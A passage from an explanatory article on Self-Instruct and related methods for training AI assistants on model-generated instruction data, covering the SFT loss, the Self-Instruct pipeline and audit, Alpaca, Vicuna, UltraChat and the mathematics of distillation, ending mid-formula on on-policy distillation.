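# Self-Instruct and model-generated instruction data for training AI assistants

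## Why have a language model write the training data for an assistant?

Self-Instruct is a method for producing an AI assistant's instruction data with a language model instead of human writers. Instruction data consists of pairs of an instruction and a response, sometimes with an extra input such as an article to summarize. Wang, Kordi and colleagues introduced the method in *SELF-INSTRUCT* (2022). They wrote 175 example tasks by hand, had OpenAI's GPT-3 produce about 52,000 more, and trained GPT-3 on the result. Other groups tried variations within a year. By 2026, generated data had largely replaced human-written data for this stage of training, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook he keeps updating.

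Assistants need such data because of how language models start out. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Given an instruction, it continues the text, and the continuation need not be an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, printed a clear case. Their prompt, in French, asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, a base model, produced three more writing assignments, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a child with an imaginary friend who lets him travel through time. InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI made from GPT-3, began the story. (The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate the point, but they did not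 pick among the outputs.)

The base model's problem is often the form of its answers more than its knowledge. In Lambert's example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. An assistant trained from the same base model answers in two sentences. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) likewise describes OpenAI's training as unlocking capabilities that GPT-3 already had.

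### Supervised fine-tuning

The first step from base model to assistant is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training on instruction data until the model reproduces the responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, except that only the response counts. For an instruction P (including any input) and a response made of tokens r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, the loss is

L = − Σⱼ log p(rⱼ | P, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

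where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The sum runs over the response, and trainers usually divide it by the number of response tokens in the data.

Suppose the instruction is to name the capital of France, and the response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the three terms of the loss are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.61, which add up to 2.41. Two thirds of the loss comes from the end marker, so training corrects the model most for failing to stop, a mistake that base models make.

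The instruction tokens supply context but add no terms to the loss, since an assistant has to answer its users and doesn't need to predict what they will type. This convention may not be the best one. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that a small weight on the instruction tokens improved some results when the responses in the data were short. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on the two parts. The usual setting never gave the best average over five benchmarks, and the best setting beat it by an average of 6.55 percent in relative terms. That figure probably overstates the advantage, because the researchers chose the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they reported. Nine of the fifteen gains were also below 5 percent. Wang and colleagues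 followed the convention and gave the instruction tokens no weight.

Training with this loss teaches the student to imitate whoever wrote the responses. The instructions determine the range of requests the student practices on.

### InstructGPT and the trouble with human data

InstructGPT set the pattern for training an assistant, and it relied on people throughout. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They wrote example responses, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, with nine outputs yielding 36 pairs, and used them to train a reward model to give the preferred response in each pair a higher score. In the last stage, the assistant answered 31,000 further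 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned model. The ranking and reinforcement stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

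Fine-tuning the largest model on the demonstrations took only a little over a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Most of the difficulty lay in the human work. Wang and colleagues observed that writing instruction data takes creativity to invent new tasks and expertise to solve them, and people with both charge for their time. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading model costs under a cent. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites an early comparison for a much simpler job, labeling sentences as positive or negative. Human workers cost $221 to $300 for 3,000 sentences, while GPT-3 generated as many examples for $14.37. But a classifier trained on 6,000 of GPT-3's examples reached only 76 percent accuracy, against 88 percent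 for one trained on 3,000 human-labeled sentences.

OpenAI kept the data it had paid for private, so outsiders could not reuse it. Many of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into the company's test page. The demonstration set was also less rich than its size suggests. Contractors wrote 11,295 of its training prompts, and only 1,430 came from customers. OpenAI also built several training examples from one instruction by varying the worked examples shown with it. Half of the demonstrations for contractor-written prompts were at most 18 tokens long.

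Researchers outside the company did have public collections:

- Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) covers 1,616 language-processing tasks, each with a written definition and examples.
- The T0 collection (2021) grew out of a shared library of prompt templates, which came to hold about 2,000 templates for some 170 existing datasets.
- The FLAN collection (2021) does the same for 62 existing datasets.
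- OpenAssistant Conversations (2023) contains about 161,000 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,000 volunteers.
- Dolly (2023) contains about 15,000 instruction-response pairs by employees of the software company Databricks.

T0 and FLAN can supply millions of examples, but people wrote only the templates. The content comes from older academic benchmarks, whose designers favored tasks that a program can score, such as classification and short question answering. Those tasks made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much this mismatch matters by fine-tuning GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each collection. When contractors compared the results with output from a model trained on OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations, they preferred the FLAN model's output about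 30 percent of the time and the T0 model's about 27 percent. The test somewhat favored OpenAI's model, because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts. Still, the gap is large given that the other two datasets were more than seventy times bigger, which suggests that matching what users ask for can matter more than the number of examples.

OpenAssistant and Dolly are closer to real use, but they appeared in the spring of 2023, after Self-Instruct. Dolly is about the size of OpenAI's demonstration set, which gives some idea of how much data volunteers at a single company can write.

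### Seed, generate, filter, train

Having a language model write the data is one way around these limits, and GPT-3's response to the frog prompt suggests why this can work even with a base model. GPT-3 wrote three usable new instructions instead of the story. A base model shown a list of tasks tends to extend the list, and Self-Instruct uses this tendency to generate data.

All the main methods share a four-step skeleton:

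1. Seed: people write a small amount of material, such as example tasks or a list of rules.
2. Generate: a language model, the teacher, expands the seed into many instructions, responses or both.
3. Filter: rules or another model discard examples that are broken, repetitive or poor.
4. Train: a model, the student, goes through SFT on what remains.

The teacher and student may be the same model, as in Self-Instruct. Training a student on the outputs of a different, usually stronger teacher is called distillation. The best-known early example is Alpaca, a Stanford project from March 2023. Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite existing instructions into harder ones. Instruction backtranslation uses an already published passage as the response and has a model write an instruction to fit it. Principle-driven self-alignment has a base model produce responses under a set of written rules, then trains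 the same model on those responses.

| Method | Who writes the instruction | Who writes the response | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | The base model that will become the student | The same base model | 175 example tasks |
| Distillation (Alpaca) | A stronger teacher | The stronger teacher | The example tasks from Self-Instruct |
| Evol-Instruct | A teacher, by rewriting existing instructions | A teacher | Rewriting prompts and a starting set of instructions, which may itself be generated |
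| Instruction backtranslation | A model, working backward from a text | People, who wrote the text for other purposes | Web text and a small set of example pairs |
| Principle-driven self-alignment | Mostly the base model | The base model, guided by the rules | Written rules, a few worked examples and seed instructions |

Generated datasets have grown since the first ones. Lambert estimates that Alpaca's 52,000 examples come to about 10 million training tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of worked reasoning, has on the order of 10 billion tokens.

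### What counts as success

The goal of this training is usually called alignment, a term that covers several things. Ouyang and colleagues adopted the well-known formula that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. For assistants trained on generated data, the relevant abilities are following instructions, being helpful and being safe, and a model can be good at one but not another. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarization, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text. But OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and when instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Good scores for following instructions are therefore not evidence of safety, which has to be tested separately.

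The most common test of helpfulness is a comparison. Two models answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. OpenAI paid people to judge. Most later researchers have prompted a language model to judge instead, because it is faster and far cheaper. AlpacaEval, a test used throughout this literature, compares each model with a fixed opponent on 805 prompts. In the first version the opponent is text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model in the InstructGPT line. A model whose answers the judge prefers on 483 prompts has a win rate of 60 percent, and 50 percent means parity with text-davinci-003. The second version uses a much stronger opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, so the same model scores far lower. The choice of judge also matters. Chatterjee and colleagues, for instance, used the small model GPT-4o-mini. Model judges have known biases,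 including a preference for their own writing. Human judges are imperfect too, since the contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

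## How does Self-Instruct turn 175 examples into 52,000 instructions?

Self-Instruct works as a loop: each prompt gives GPT-3 a few example tasks, GPT-3 generates new ones, a filter removes some of them, and the rest join the pool that supplies examples for later prompts. Wang and colleagues started the pool with 175 seed tasks, which they and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote without consulting existing datasets. Each seed has one instruction and one instance, which is an input (sometimes empty) and its response. Twenty-five of the seeds are classification tasks, where the response must come from a short list of labels, and the other 150 allow more open responses.

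### Writing a new instruction

For each prompt, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two written by GPT-3 in earlier rounds. The generated ones are there to add variety. The prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists the eight as Task 1 to Task 8, and ends with "Task 9:". GPT-3 writes Task 9 and continues until the program stops it at Task 16, so one prompt can yield up to seven new instructions.

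Suppose, to invent an example, that Task 9 comes out as "Given a recipe, decide whether it is suitable for vegetarians." Before this instruction joins the pool, the program compares it with every instruction already there, using a measure of word overlap called ROUGE-L. The measure depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual balanced score is

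ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts. A new instruction gets in only if it scores below 0.7 against every existing one.

Suppose the recipe task is added to the pool, and GPT-3 later writes "Given a recipe, say whether it is suitable for vegans." Both instructions have ten words, and eight of them match in order (given, a, recipe, whether, it, is, suitable, for). The score is 2 × 8 / (10 + 10) = 0.8, so the program discards the new instruction. Now suppose GPT-3 writes "Can a vegetarian eat the dish described below?" The longest sequence it shares with the first recipe task is the word "a", so it scores 2 × 1 / (10 + 8) = 0.11 and passes. The filter has rejected a task with different answers and accepted one that rewords the first, because ROUGE-L doesn't measure meaning. But it takes little computation, and it keeps GPT-3 from filling the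 pool with near copies of one sentence.

Other rules remove instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", which usually refer to something a text-only model can't process. They also remove instructions that are too short or too long, but Wang and colleagues don't give the limits. A generation script from Alpaca, hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, drops instructions of three words or fewer or more than 150.

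### Writing the input and the response

The recipe task still needs a recipe and an answer. How GPT-3 writes them depends on whether the task is a classification task, so the program first has GPT-3 label it yes or no. The prompt shows 31 seed instructions, each followed by the correct label (12 yes, 19 no), and ends with the new instruction. For the recipe task, the label should be yes.

For open tasks, GPT-3 writes the input before the output. The prompt contains several complete examples from other tasks, whose form GPT-3 follows. Given "Write a shopping list for this recipe", it would make up a recipe and then the list. The researchers found that this order works badly for classification, because the inputs tend to fall under one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence. A model trained on such data would see the same answer nearly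 every time and could learn to give it whatever the input.

Self-Instruct therefore reverses the order for classification tasks. GPT-3 writes each possible label first, then an input to fit it. For the recipe task, it might write two instances, "Suitable" followed by a recipe for lentil soup and "Not suitable" followed by one for pasta with bacon.

Finally, the program drops exact duplicates, instances that have the same input but different responses, and instances whose response only repeats the input. If GPT-3 had put the same lentil soup under both labels, the program would drop both instances.

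The remaining examples are ordinary instruction data. The program joins the instruction and the recipe into a prompt, and the target response is the single word "Suitable". The layout varies between examples, such as with or without "Task:" at the start, so that the fine-tuned model doesn't depend on one format. Generating the whole dataset cost about $600 at OpenAI's December 2022 prices, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it for two passes cost $338.

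### The yield and the audit

The process produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every seed, with 82,439 instances. About 22 percent of the instructions are classification tasks, and 44 percent of the instances have no input. The texts are short, averaging 16 words per instruction and 19 per response. To gauge variety, Wang and colleagues extracted the main verb of each instruction and its object, as in "write a story". The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered only 14 percent of the dataset. That figure makes the data look somewhat more varied than it is, since about half of the instructions had no such verb-object pair.

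Quality was much more mixed. One of the researchers checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the response correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three parts valid? | 54% |

With a sample of 200, the last figure could be off by about seven points either way. The checker also seems to have been lenient. One example that passed describes tying shoelaces as wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end. Among the examples that failed, the response to "What is your salary?" was a few lines of Python code. In another, the task was to find which of six interview candidates had the highest salary, but the input was only rows of consecutive numbers and the response was "Highest salary". In notes published with the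 data, Wang and colleagues warn that 46 percent of it may have problems and advise users to be careful.

### Tests of the trained model

The first test used 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the public collection of language-processing tasks, with 100 instances each. Each model saw only a task's definition and an input, and its score was the ROUGE-L overlap between its output and the reference answer, multiplied by 100. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before training and 39.9 after it. The natural comparison is InstructGPT-001, an early release that OpenAI had made by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. It scored 40.8. (Later releases used more data or other training methods.)

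The rise of 33 points exaggerates how much GPT-3 learned. The untrained model tended to write repetitive or irrelevant text and often failed to stop after answering, which lowers a ROUGE-L score sharply. If the right answer to the recipe task is "Suitable", and a model writes "Suitable" followed by 50 irrelevant words, its score is 2 × 1 / (51 + 1), or about 4 out of 100. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025), reports two other results on the same 119 tasks. Copying the input as the answer scores 14.2, compared with the untrained model's 6.8. GPT-3 scores 45.0 without any training if the prompt includes two solved examples of the task. Solved examples also make the task clearer, so the comparison isn't exact, but GPT-3 evidently had much of the necessary ability already. A large part of the 33 points probably comes from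 answering in the expected form and then stopping.

The second test was closer to what people want from an assistant. Some of the researchers wrote 252 new tasks in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of them then rated the models' responses, shown in random order without the models' names. They gave an A to satisfying responses, a B to acceptable ones with minor flaws, a C to relevant ones with serious errors, and a D to irrelevant or invalid ones. The published results come from one rater, and the other's showed the same trends. The raters' agreement on whether a response was acceptable (A or B) was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

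The table combines both tests, and its rating counts come from Wang's dissertation. For the T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions rows, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from each collection.

| Model | Super-NaturalInstructions score | A ratings (of 252) | A or B ratings (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3 + T0 data | 37.9 | 44 | 75 |
| GPT-3 + Super-NaturalInstructions data | 49.5 | 74 | 104 |
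| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 112 | 161 |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions data | 51.6 | 83 | 137 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 | 128 | 173 |
| InstructGPT-002 | not tested | 168 | 208 |
| InstructGPT-003 | not tested | 192 | 222 |

The Self-Instruct model gave an acceptable response to 64 percent of the tasks and InstructGPT-001 to 69 percent, a difference of only 12 tasks that may well be chance. On the other hand, people from the same group wrote the seeds and the test, and the test instructions resemble the seeds more than the Super-NaturalInstructions ones do (an average ROUGE-L of 0.34 against 0.21 for the closest match). This may have helped the Self-Instruct model a little. In one odd failure, the model was asked to write a ticket asking colleagues to set up a new employee, but it wrote an email asking a manager how such setups work.

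The two tests also gave conflicting results. Adding the academic tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions to the Self-Instruct data raised the score on the academic benchmark from 39.9 to 51.6 but cut the number of acceptable responses on the user-style tasks from 161 to 137.

### More data or better data?

Wang and colleagues repeated the user-style test with GPT-3 models they had trained on smaller portions of the data. The model trained on only the 175 seeds, which people with real uses in mind had written in a few hours, earned an A on 31.0 percent of the tasks, or about 78 of them. That is slightly more than the model trained on 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large academic collection, and far more than T0. The seeds therefore account for most of the improvement over the untrained model, which earned no A.

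With the full generated dataset, the share rose to 44.4 percent, but about 16,000 instructions were enough for nearly all of that gain. Scores on the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark stopped improving after several hundred instructions.

Better responses helped more. The researchers kept the instructions and inputs but had InstructGPT-003, then the best general-purpose model available, rewrite all the responses. GPT-3 trained on this version earned an A on 54.4 percent of the tasks, ten percentage points more than with its own responses and slightly more than InstructGPT-001, which earned an A on 50.8 percent. Evidently, GPT-3's instructions were good enough to train a better assistant, and its responses were limiting the results. But training on a stronger model's responses is distillation, the method Alpaca used a few months later.

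### Why did flawed data help at all?

About 42 percent of the responses in the original data were wrong or unacceptable, yet training on the data turned a model that could hardly follow an instruction into one that usually could. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the flawed examples still have the right format or are partly correct. The salary example is useless as information about salaries, but it still shows a response that answers a task briefly and then stops. The many kinds of errors push the model in different directions, while the form is nearly the same in all 82,439 instances. If GPT-3 mainly lacked the form, the data supplied it despite the errors.

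*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) offers some support. It describes models trained on an altered version of *LIMA*, a small, carefully chosen set of instructions and responses. The instructions had been turned into strings that look like gibberish to people but still carry meaning for a language model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, these models won 48.82 percent of the time on average against models trained on the normal version, close to parity. Models trained with random or empty instructions did much worse. So an instruction can be badly garbled as long as it still bears some relation to the response. However, the responses in this experiment were intact, and responses are the weakest part of the Self-Instruct data.

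The evidence on wrong responses is less comforting. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), a study led by the first author of Self-Instruct, fine-tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on various public datasets. Training on the Self-Instruct data lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 42.3 to 30.4, where guessing would give 25. Its score on a programming test fell from 28.6 to 12.5. On open-ended requests, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of InstructGPT-003 5 percent of the time.

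Short responses could cause some of this damage. But when the same researchers trained LLaMA on Unnatural Instructions, a dataset with even shorter responses from a better teacher model, its MMLU score rose to 46.4 and its programming score fell only to 23.9. Bad answers are therefore a more likely cause than short ones, although the instructions in the two datasets also differ. GPT-3 may have had similar losses when it was trained on its own data, but neither of the original tests measured factual knowledge separately, so they would not have revealed a decline in it.

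Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the method. Language models are best at what was common in their pretraining text, so the gains may be concentrated in common kinds of request, and the fine-tuned model may handle rare ones badly. The method might also work best with very large models, which groups with little computing power couldn't run. Because the model learns from its own writing, the loop could amplify social stereotypes it picked up in pretraining. The lopsided labels in classification tasks were a mild example of this problem, since they reflected GPT-3's existing biases.

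### Unnatural Instructions and the word "self"

In the same month, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) published a very similar method in *Unnatural Instructions*. They needed only 15 seeds, in five sets of three, all from the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, and estimated that a person could write that many in about an hour. Each prompt shows the model one set, and the model writes a fourth example with an instruction, an input and any constraints on the answer, such as having to be "yes" or "no". In this step the model picks words with some randomness, for variety. It writes the response in a second step, always taking the most probable word, for accuracy. Combining the two steps lowered the score of a student trained on 2,000 examples from 46.9 to 45.2.

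The filters were lighter than those of Self-Instruct, removing only incomplete examples, exact duplicates and copies of the prompt, and they left 68,478 examples. The model then rephrased each instruction in looser language, usually in two ways, which brought the total to 240,670. Each example cost an estimated one cent, compared with at least 50 cents for human work. The researchers audited 200 examples and found 113 correct (56.5 percent), almost the same share as for Self-Instruct.

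An 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, trained on 64,000 of the generated examples, scored 51.9 on Super-NaturalInstructions. The same model scored 54.0 when trained on 64,000 examples from that collection. On LMentry, a test of elementary language skills, the model trained on generated data scored higher, 42.0 to 34.6, and adding the rephrased instructions raised its score to 50.7. As with the user-style tasks in Self-Instruct, the generated data did best on the test that least resembled the academic collection.

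The main difference is the teacher model. Honovich and colleagues used text-davinci-002 (InstructGPT-002 in the table above), which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. The 15 seeds understate the human labor behind the dataset, because much of what the student learned about answering came from people through OpenAI's training data. Wang and colleagues observe that this amounts to distilling an already trained assistant. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 generated its own training data, and the only human-written examples in the process were the 175 seeds.

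Honovich and colleagues also measured how much the choice of teacher mattered, by training students on 2,000 examples from different sources and scoring them on Super-NaturalInstructions:

| Instructions and inputs by | Responses by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

A base model can evidently invent tasks nearly as well as a trained assistant can, but the method failed when GPT-3 wrote the responses. They often began with the correct answer and then drifted into repetition or side topics, because GPT-3 didn't stop after answering.

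That seems to contradict Self-Instruct, where GPT-3 wrote every response and the student did well. The prompts probably explain the difference. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 the instruction, the input and the word "Output:", with no solved examples. Self-Instruct's prompt is a list of solved tasks, each starting with "Task:". When GPT-3 finishes an answer, it tends to begin the next item in the list, and the program cuts the text off as soon as "Task:" appears. This removes the rambling, so the student learns from the responses where an answer ends. Stopping was one of the main things GPT-3 had to learn, and it learned this partly from the cutoff rule. GPT-3 generated the content of the data, but people supplied the seeds, the prompts and the rule.

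Later projects use the name even more loosely. CAMEL-AI, an open-source project for building systems of AI agents, offers a "self-instruct pipeline" and demonstrates it with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the generator. By default, CAMEL-AI's code still mixes six human-written examples with two generated ones and filters by length, keywords and ROUGE similarity. The procedure doesn't require a model to train on the data it writes, so the name now describes a way of generating instructions, regardless of which model trains on them.

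## What changes when a stronger model writes the answers?

Self-Instruct's weak point was the quality of GPT-3's responses, and Wang and colleagues trained a better model after having InstructGPT-003 rewrite them. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University built on this idea in *Alpaca*. They had the same model, which OpenAI sold as text-davinci-003, write both the instructions and the responses, then trained another company's base model on this data.

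### Alpaca

The base model was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers the month before. The Stanford group generated about 52,000 examples from the 175 Self-Instruct seeds, using a simpler pipeline. According to the notes in Alpaca's code repository, text-davinci-003 wrote 20 complete tasks per prompt, with one instance for each instruction, and the pipeline dropped Self-Instruct's separate handling of classification tasks. The prompt also listed requirements for a good task, since text-davinci-003 could already follow instructions.

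Generating the data cost less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors, which would have cost less than $100 to rent from most cloud providers.

Five students from the group then compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on the user-style tasks from the Self-Instruct paper, without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The researchers were surprised and warned that the test might be too small and too narrow. With 179 comparisons, Alpaca's share of the wins could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction. The tasks were also easy, and text-davinci-003 had already done well on most of them in the Self-Instruct study. The Vicuna Team (2023), who built another assistant later that month, objected that good chatbots all do so well on these tasks that people struggle to tell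 their answers apart.

Alpaca's flaws were easier to see outside the test. It often made things up, apparently more than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. It could also produce well-written misinformation, and the researchers reported toxic language and stereotypes as well. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short. Other researchers soon showed in detail that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its style without gaining its knowledge. The Alpaca researchers later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

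### After Alpaca

The Vicuna Team, from UC Berkeley and several other universities, changed the source of the instructions by collecting about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Users had written the instructions for their own purposes, and ChatGPT had written the answers.

Many real conversations run to several turns, while each Alpaca example has one instruction and one response. The team therefore computed the loss on all of the chatbot's turns and none of the user's. They raised the maximum length of a training example from 512 tokens to 2,048, split longer conversations, and removed some inappropriate or poor samples. Training the 13-billion-parameter model cost about $300. Using GPT-4 as a judge has its own problems, but it rated Vicuna's answers above Alpaca's on more than 90 percent of 80 questions. Vicuna was still poor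 at mathematics and reasoning. It had a newer teacher, real users' questions and longer examples, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

In April 2023, Peng, Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*. They kept Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and inputs but had GPT-4 write new responses. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the same schedule, so only the responses changed. Crowd workers then compared the two models on the 252 user-style tasks. They found the model trained on GPT-4's responses more helpful 54.12 percent of the time and Alpaca more helpful 19.74 percent of the time, with ties making up the rest. Most votes on honesty and harmlessness were ties, with Alpaca slightly ahead. GPT-4's responses also tended to be longer than text-davinci-003's, which may have made them seem more helpful.

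The crowd workers rated the GPT-4 student about as highly as GPT-4 itself. This probably reflects the easy test more than the student's ability, because GPT-4 scored the student lower than itself on Vicuna's 80 questions. The student even averaged lower than Alpaca on word overlap with the reference answers in Unnatural Instructions. Many of those answers are very short, and the student tended to surround the right one with conversational padding.

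Later in 2023, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, removed human users from the conversation altogether. Their dataset, UltraChat, contains about 1.5 million dialogues between two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user and the other the assistant. The main difficulty was getting enough variety in the opening lines, which came from three sources:

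- For questions about the world, ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, and then questions about every subtopic. More questions came from the 10,000 people, places and things that Wikipedia mentions most often. The researchers kept about 500,000 questions.
- For creative work, ChatGPT wrote instructions for 20 types of text, such as poems, emails and legal documents, and made about 80 percent of them more detailed in a second pass.
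- For work on existing text, the researchers took 100,000 passages from the web, and ChatGPT wrote five instructions for each.

When given only the dialogue so far, the copy playing the user tended to slip into the role of the assistant. To counter this, the researchers used prompts that gave it a personality and restated its goal. They also deleted overly polite remarks that no real user would make. The average dialogue has 3.8 rounds and 1,467 tokens, compared with 91 tokens for an Alpaca example.

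Human checkers rated 500 of the dialogues and gave the assistant's answers 0.96 out of 1 for helpfulness and 0.99 for honesty. The honesty score is probably too high, because the checkers could skip any dialogue whose facts were hard to verify. Helpfulness was lowest (0.89) for tasks based on existing text, where the simulated user often asked about things the passage didn't contain. GPT-4 gave a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on UltraChat 9.00 out of 10, compared with 8.78 for Vicuna and 8.04 for Alpaca. The gain over Vicuna is small, given that the UltraChat model was trained on about twenty times as many conversations.

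| Dataset | Who wrote the instructions | Who wrote the responses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from 175 human seeds | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 examples |
| Vicuna's data | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | 70,000 conversations |
| GPT-4 version of Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 52,000 examples |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT, playing the user | ChatGPT | 1.5 million conversations |

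### What is the student learning to match?

Distillation is older than these assistants. In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) proposed a version for machine translation that needs only the teacher's text. The teacher translates every sentence in the training set, and the student trains on those translations as if people had written them. Alpaca does the same with instructions instead of sentences. Lambert writes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that most of what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data of this kind.

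Even so, training on the text alone pulls the student toward the teacher's probabilities. For an instruction x, let q(y | x) be the probability that the teacher writes the response y, and p(y | x) the probability that the student does. If the training responses are random samples from the teacher, the student's average loss on x is the cross-entropy

H(q, p) = − Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Adding and subtracting Σ q log q splits it into two parts:

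H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) = − Σ q(y | x) log q(y | x)

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

H(q), the teacher's entropy, measures how varied the teacher's responses are, and training the student can't change it. The other part of the loss is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and positive otherwise. Any change that lowers the loss must therefore bring the student closer to the teacher, as measured by this divergence.

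Suppose the instruction is "Suggest a pet for a small apartment", and the teacher gives only three responses: a cat, a hamster and, occasionally, a tiger. The table compares two possible students. The last column swaps p and q in the KL formula.

| Model | Cat | Hamster | Tiger | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
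| Student A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

In both students' rows, the cross-entropy is the teacher's 0.78 plus the forward KL. Fine-tuning favors student A, which recommends a tiger a third of the time, over student B, which gives sensible advice 98 percent of the time. Student B has the higher cross-entropy because nearly half of the training responses are "a hamster", and it gives that response a probability of only 0.02. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have a lower cross-entropy than either. But a small model often can't match a large one, and forward KL then favors a student that covers everything the teacher might write, even if it also gives some bad responses.

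The equation is exact only for plain random samples. Peng and colleagues sampled from GPT-4 this way, except that they limited answers to 512 tokens. Kim and Rush instead used the most probable translation a search could find, so their student learned to favor the teacher's top choice. Filtering the data also changes the target. If a filter removes every answer that suggests a tiger, the student learns to imitate a teacher that never suggests one.

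The training loss is also averaged over only the instructions in the dataset, so it doesn't measure how the student answers any others. A student trained only on recipes and emails could match its teacher perfectly on those, but its answers about tax law would depend on its pretraining and on how well the training generalizes.

A similar gap can appear partway through a response. During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it must continue from text unlike any in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely, especially in long chains of reasoning.

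### On-policy distillation

One remedy is to have the student write the responses and the teacher score them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the American AI company published in October 2025, popularized this approach, building on work by academic groups and by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen3. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. The teacher reads the student's response and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. The student's reward for a token is

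reward = log q(token | text so far) − log p(token | text so far)

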